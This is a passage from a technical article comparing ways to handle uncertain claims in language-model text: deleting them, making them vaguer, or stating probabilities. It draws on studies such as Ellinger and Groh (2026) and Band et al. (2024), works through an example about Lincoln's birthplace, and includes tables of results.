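$$I(c)=1-\frac{\ln N_c}{\ln N}$$

N is the number of people in a database, and N_c is the number for whom the claim would be true. Of 12,352,844 people in Wikidata, 20,313 were born in London and 135,340 in England, so "born in London" scores 0.39 and "born in England" scores 0.28. By this measure, replacing London with England keeps about 70% of the information.

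Suppose the database lists one person born on the farm where Lincoln was born, five born near Hodgenville and 5,000 born in Kentucky. The three claims about his birthplace then score 1, 0.90 and 0.48. "Kentucky" keeps almost half of the information, but it doesn't help a reader who needs the town.

Goren and colleagues plotted the error rate against the share of information kept, for five models. Making doubtful claims vaguer instead of deleting them reduced the area under this curve by 10% to 36% on biographies and by 10% to 20% on questions about other subjects. The full method, with its series of versions, reduced the area by an average of 7% on biographies and 8% on the other questions compared with revising each doubtful claim only once. Human and language model judges generally preferred the vaguer texts to the originals, though how strongly depended on the model.

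### Training models to choose the level of detail

Ellinger and Groh (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence*, train models to give the less specific answer directly. They sampled 20 answers to each question about when and where well-known people were born and died. The training answer was the most specific value that at least 16 samples supported, or "I don't know" if the samples agreed on nothing. They also trained the models on other kinds of question, based on whether each model could pick out the correct answer from among 20 wrong ones.

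In their scoring, a correct answer earns between 0 and 1 point depending on how specific it is, a wrong answer loses 1 point, and no answer earns 0. The table shows accuracy and average score (multiplied by 100) for places of birth and death. "Best fixed level" means that any answer more specific than a set level was shortened to that level. For each model, this was the level that scored best on the test, which was the country for the first three models and the city for Gemma.

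| Model | Untrained: accuracy | Score | Best fixed level: accuracy | Score | Trained: accuracy | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2.5-1.2B | 31.1% | −34.1 | 58.7% | −7.8 | 47.6% | 9.5 |
| Ministral 3 3B | 44.1% | −12.0 | 63.8% | −4.0 | 31.9% | 4.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 40.2% | −19.3 | 61.0% | −7.8 | 65.4% | 12.5 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 59.5% | 19.2 | 59.5% | 19.2 | 61.0% | 16.5 |

The three smaller models did better by varying the level of detail than by always naming only the country. Some of the gain came from abstention. Ministral's accuracy fell, so to reach its higher score it must have abstained on at least 41% of the questions. Gemma, the largest model, scored slightly lower after training. On other kinds of question, it often gave a wrong answer where it had previously abstained.

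Ellinger and Groh also compared the models' answers with generic ones such as "an author". They ranked correct answers above abstentions and abstentions above wrong answers, and used specificity only to choose between two correct answers. Under this rule, the generic answers won more often than they lost against every model, trained or untrained. A developer who rewards vagueness without giving detail a suitable weight would therefore bring back the preference for generic statements.

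### Rewarding text that supports good forecasts

The second alternative is to keep the specific claim and state its probability. *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024) defines a model as linguistically calibrated if people who read its text can make calibrated forecasts about related questions.

They first sampled many paragraphs on each topic from Llama 2 7B. Another model summarised them into one paragraph, with confidence statements that reflected how often each claim appeared. After training Llama on these summaries, they used reinforcement learning with a simulated reader, which read a new paragraph and assigned probabilities to the possible answers to a related question. The main part of the reward was

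$$\text{reward}=\ln f(y)$$

where f(y) is the probability that the reader gave to the correct answer y. Like the Brier score, this is a proper scoring rule.

If a paragraph gives Sinking Spring Farm a 60% chance and Knob Creek 25%, and the reader adopts those numbers, the model's reward is ln 0.60 = −0.51. If the paragraph instead leads the reader to give Sinking Spring only 5%, the reward is −3.00. The reward is also low if the paragraph mentions only Kentucky when the question is about the farm, because the reader has to spread the probability over many places. The reward therefore penalises omission and vagueness, whereas factual precision does not.

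Forecasts based on the trained model's paragraphs were much better calibrated than forecasts based on paragraphs from models trained only for accuracy, and they were about as accurate or more accurate. This held for simulated and human readers on trivia questions, and for simulated readers on science questions. It also held for individual claims in biographies, a task outside the training data. The forecasts' calibration error was similar to that of several GPT-4 methods, although GPT-4 was far more accurate.

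Band and colleagues acknowledge that part of the gain in accuracy on biographies came from less precise claims. In one biography, the model gives a 75% chance that the engineer Rory Byrne was a chief designer for Formula 1 teams such as Ferrari and McLaren. It uses "certain" only for the claim that he had a profound impact on the development of Formula 1 cars, which would fit almost any well-known designer.

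Later work has continued both to train models and to rewrite finished answers. *LoVeC* (2025) also uses reinforcement learning to improve stated confidence in long answers. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) first calibrates a confidence score, then selects hedging phrases that match it and rewrites the answer with them.

The confidence scores behind such phrases can still be poorly calibrated. *Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* (2024) tested scores for individual claims. When Llama 3 8B rated its confidence in its claims from 0 to 10, the expected calibration error was 0.27 on biographies and 0.035 on questions about a wider range of subjects. When sampling frequency was used as the score, the error was 0.10 on biographies and 0.085 on the broader questions. A system that writes "60%" could therefore be well calibrated on one kind of request and poorly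 calibrated on another.

### Do readers use stated probabilities well?

Tests by Band and colleagues show that people can turn confidence statements into calibrated forecasts. But the researchers told participants to ignore what they already knew and rely on the text. In ordinary use, readers combine the text with their own beliefs and may skip the hedges.

Other evidence is limited. In a user study in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people rated their confidence in their own decisions from 1 to 7. Their ratings were about a quarter of a point higher when the AI system's certainty was high than when it was low, and about 0.14 points higher when its advice was correct. These results don't show whether the system's certainty helped people decide correctly. The cases where the system was certain may also have been easier for people.

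*Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) argues that measuring a model's calibration is often not enough to understand the risk of overreliance, so researchers also need to study what people do with its answers. It cites one study in which medium levels of uncertainty increased trust. If readers take a hedge as a sign of honesty, hedging a doubtful claim could make them rely on it more.

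Readers may also disagree about what expressions of doubt mean. Jiang and colleagues point out that "likely" has no exact value, and that "an 80% chance" could describe how sure the model is rather than how often such answers are correct. Vaguer claims avoid this problem, but they don't show readers that the system removed detail.

### One claim at 60% confidence

The table compares what happens to 100 claims like the earlier one, that Lincoln was born on Sinking Spring Farm, if the operator sets a threshold of 0.8. It assumes that the sampling frequencies are well calibrated.

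| Method | What the reader learns about Lincoln | Result for 100 such claims | What can go wrong | Who sets the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Nothing about his birthplace | 60 true and 40 false claims removed | The reader may not notice the gap | The operator |
| Vagueness | He was born near Hodgenville, Kentucky | 85 true and 15 false vaguer claims shown | The answer may be too vague, or still false | The operator, or the developer if training fixes it |
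| Stated doubt | There is a 60% chance that it was Sinking Spring Farm | 60 true and 40 false claims shown with their probability | The number may be wrong, or the reader may ignore it | The reader |

Stating the doubt lets readers with different needs make different decisions. Someone answering a quiz that takes away as many points for a wrong answer as it gives for a right one can name the farm at 60% confidence. A guidebook editor, for whom an error might do four times as much harm as a correct name does good, would need 80% and should check first. Deleting the name holds both readers to the editor's threshold. A vaguer answer helps the editor only if the guidebook doesn't need to name the farm.

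A system could also combine the two: "Lincoln was born near Hodgenville, Kentucky, probably on Sinking Spring Farm (60%)." A reader who needs only the town can stop at the first part, and one who needs the farm knows what to check. Ellinger and Groh suggest combining less specific answers with expressions of uncertainty, but haven't tested this. The system would still miss repeated errors, as semantic entropy does. If 95 of the 100 samples had named Knob Creek, it would have given the wrong farm with a stated confidence of 95% and wouldn't have made the claim vaguer.
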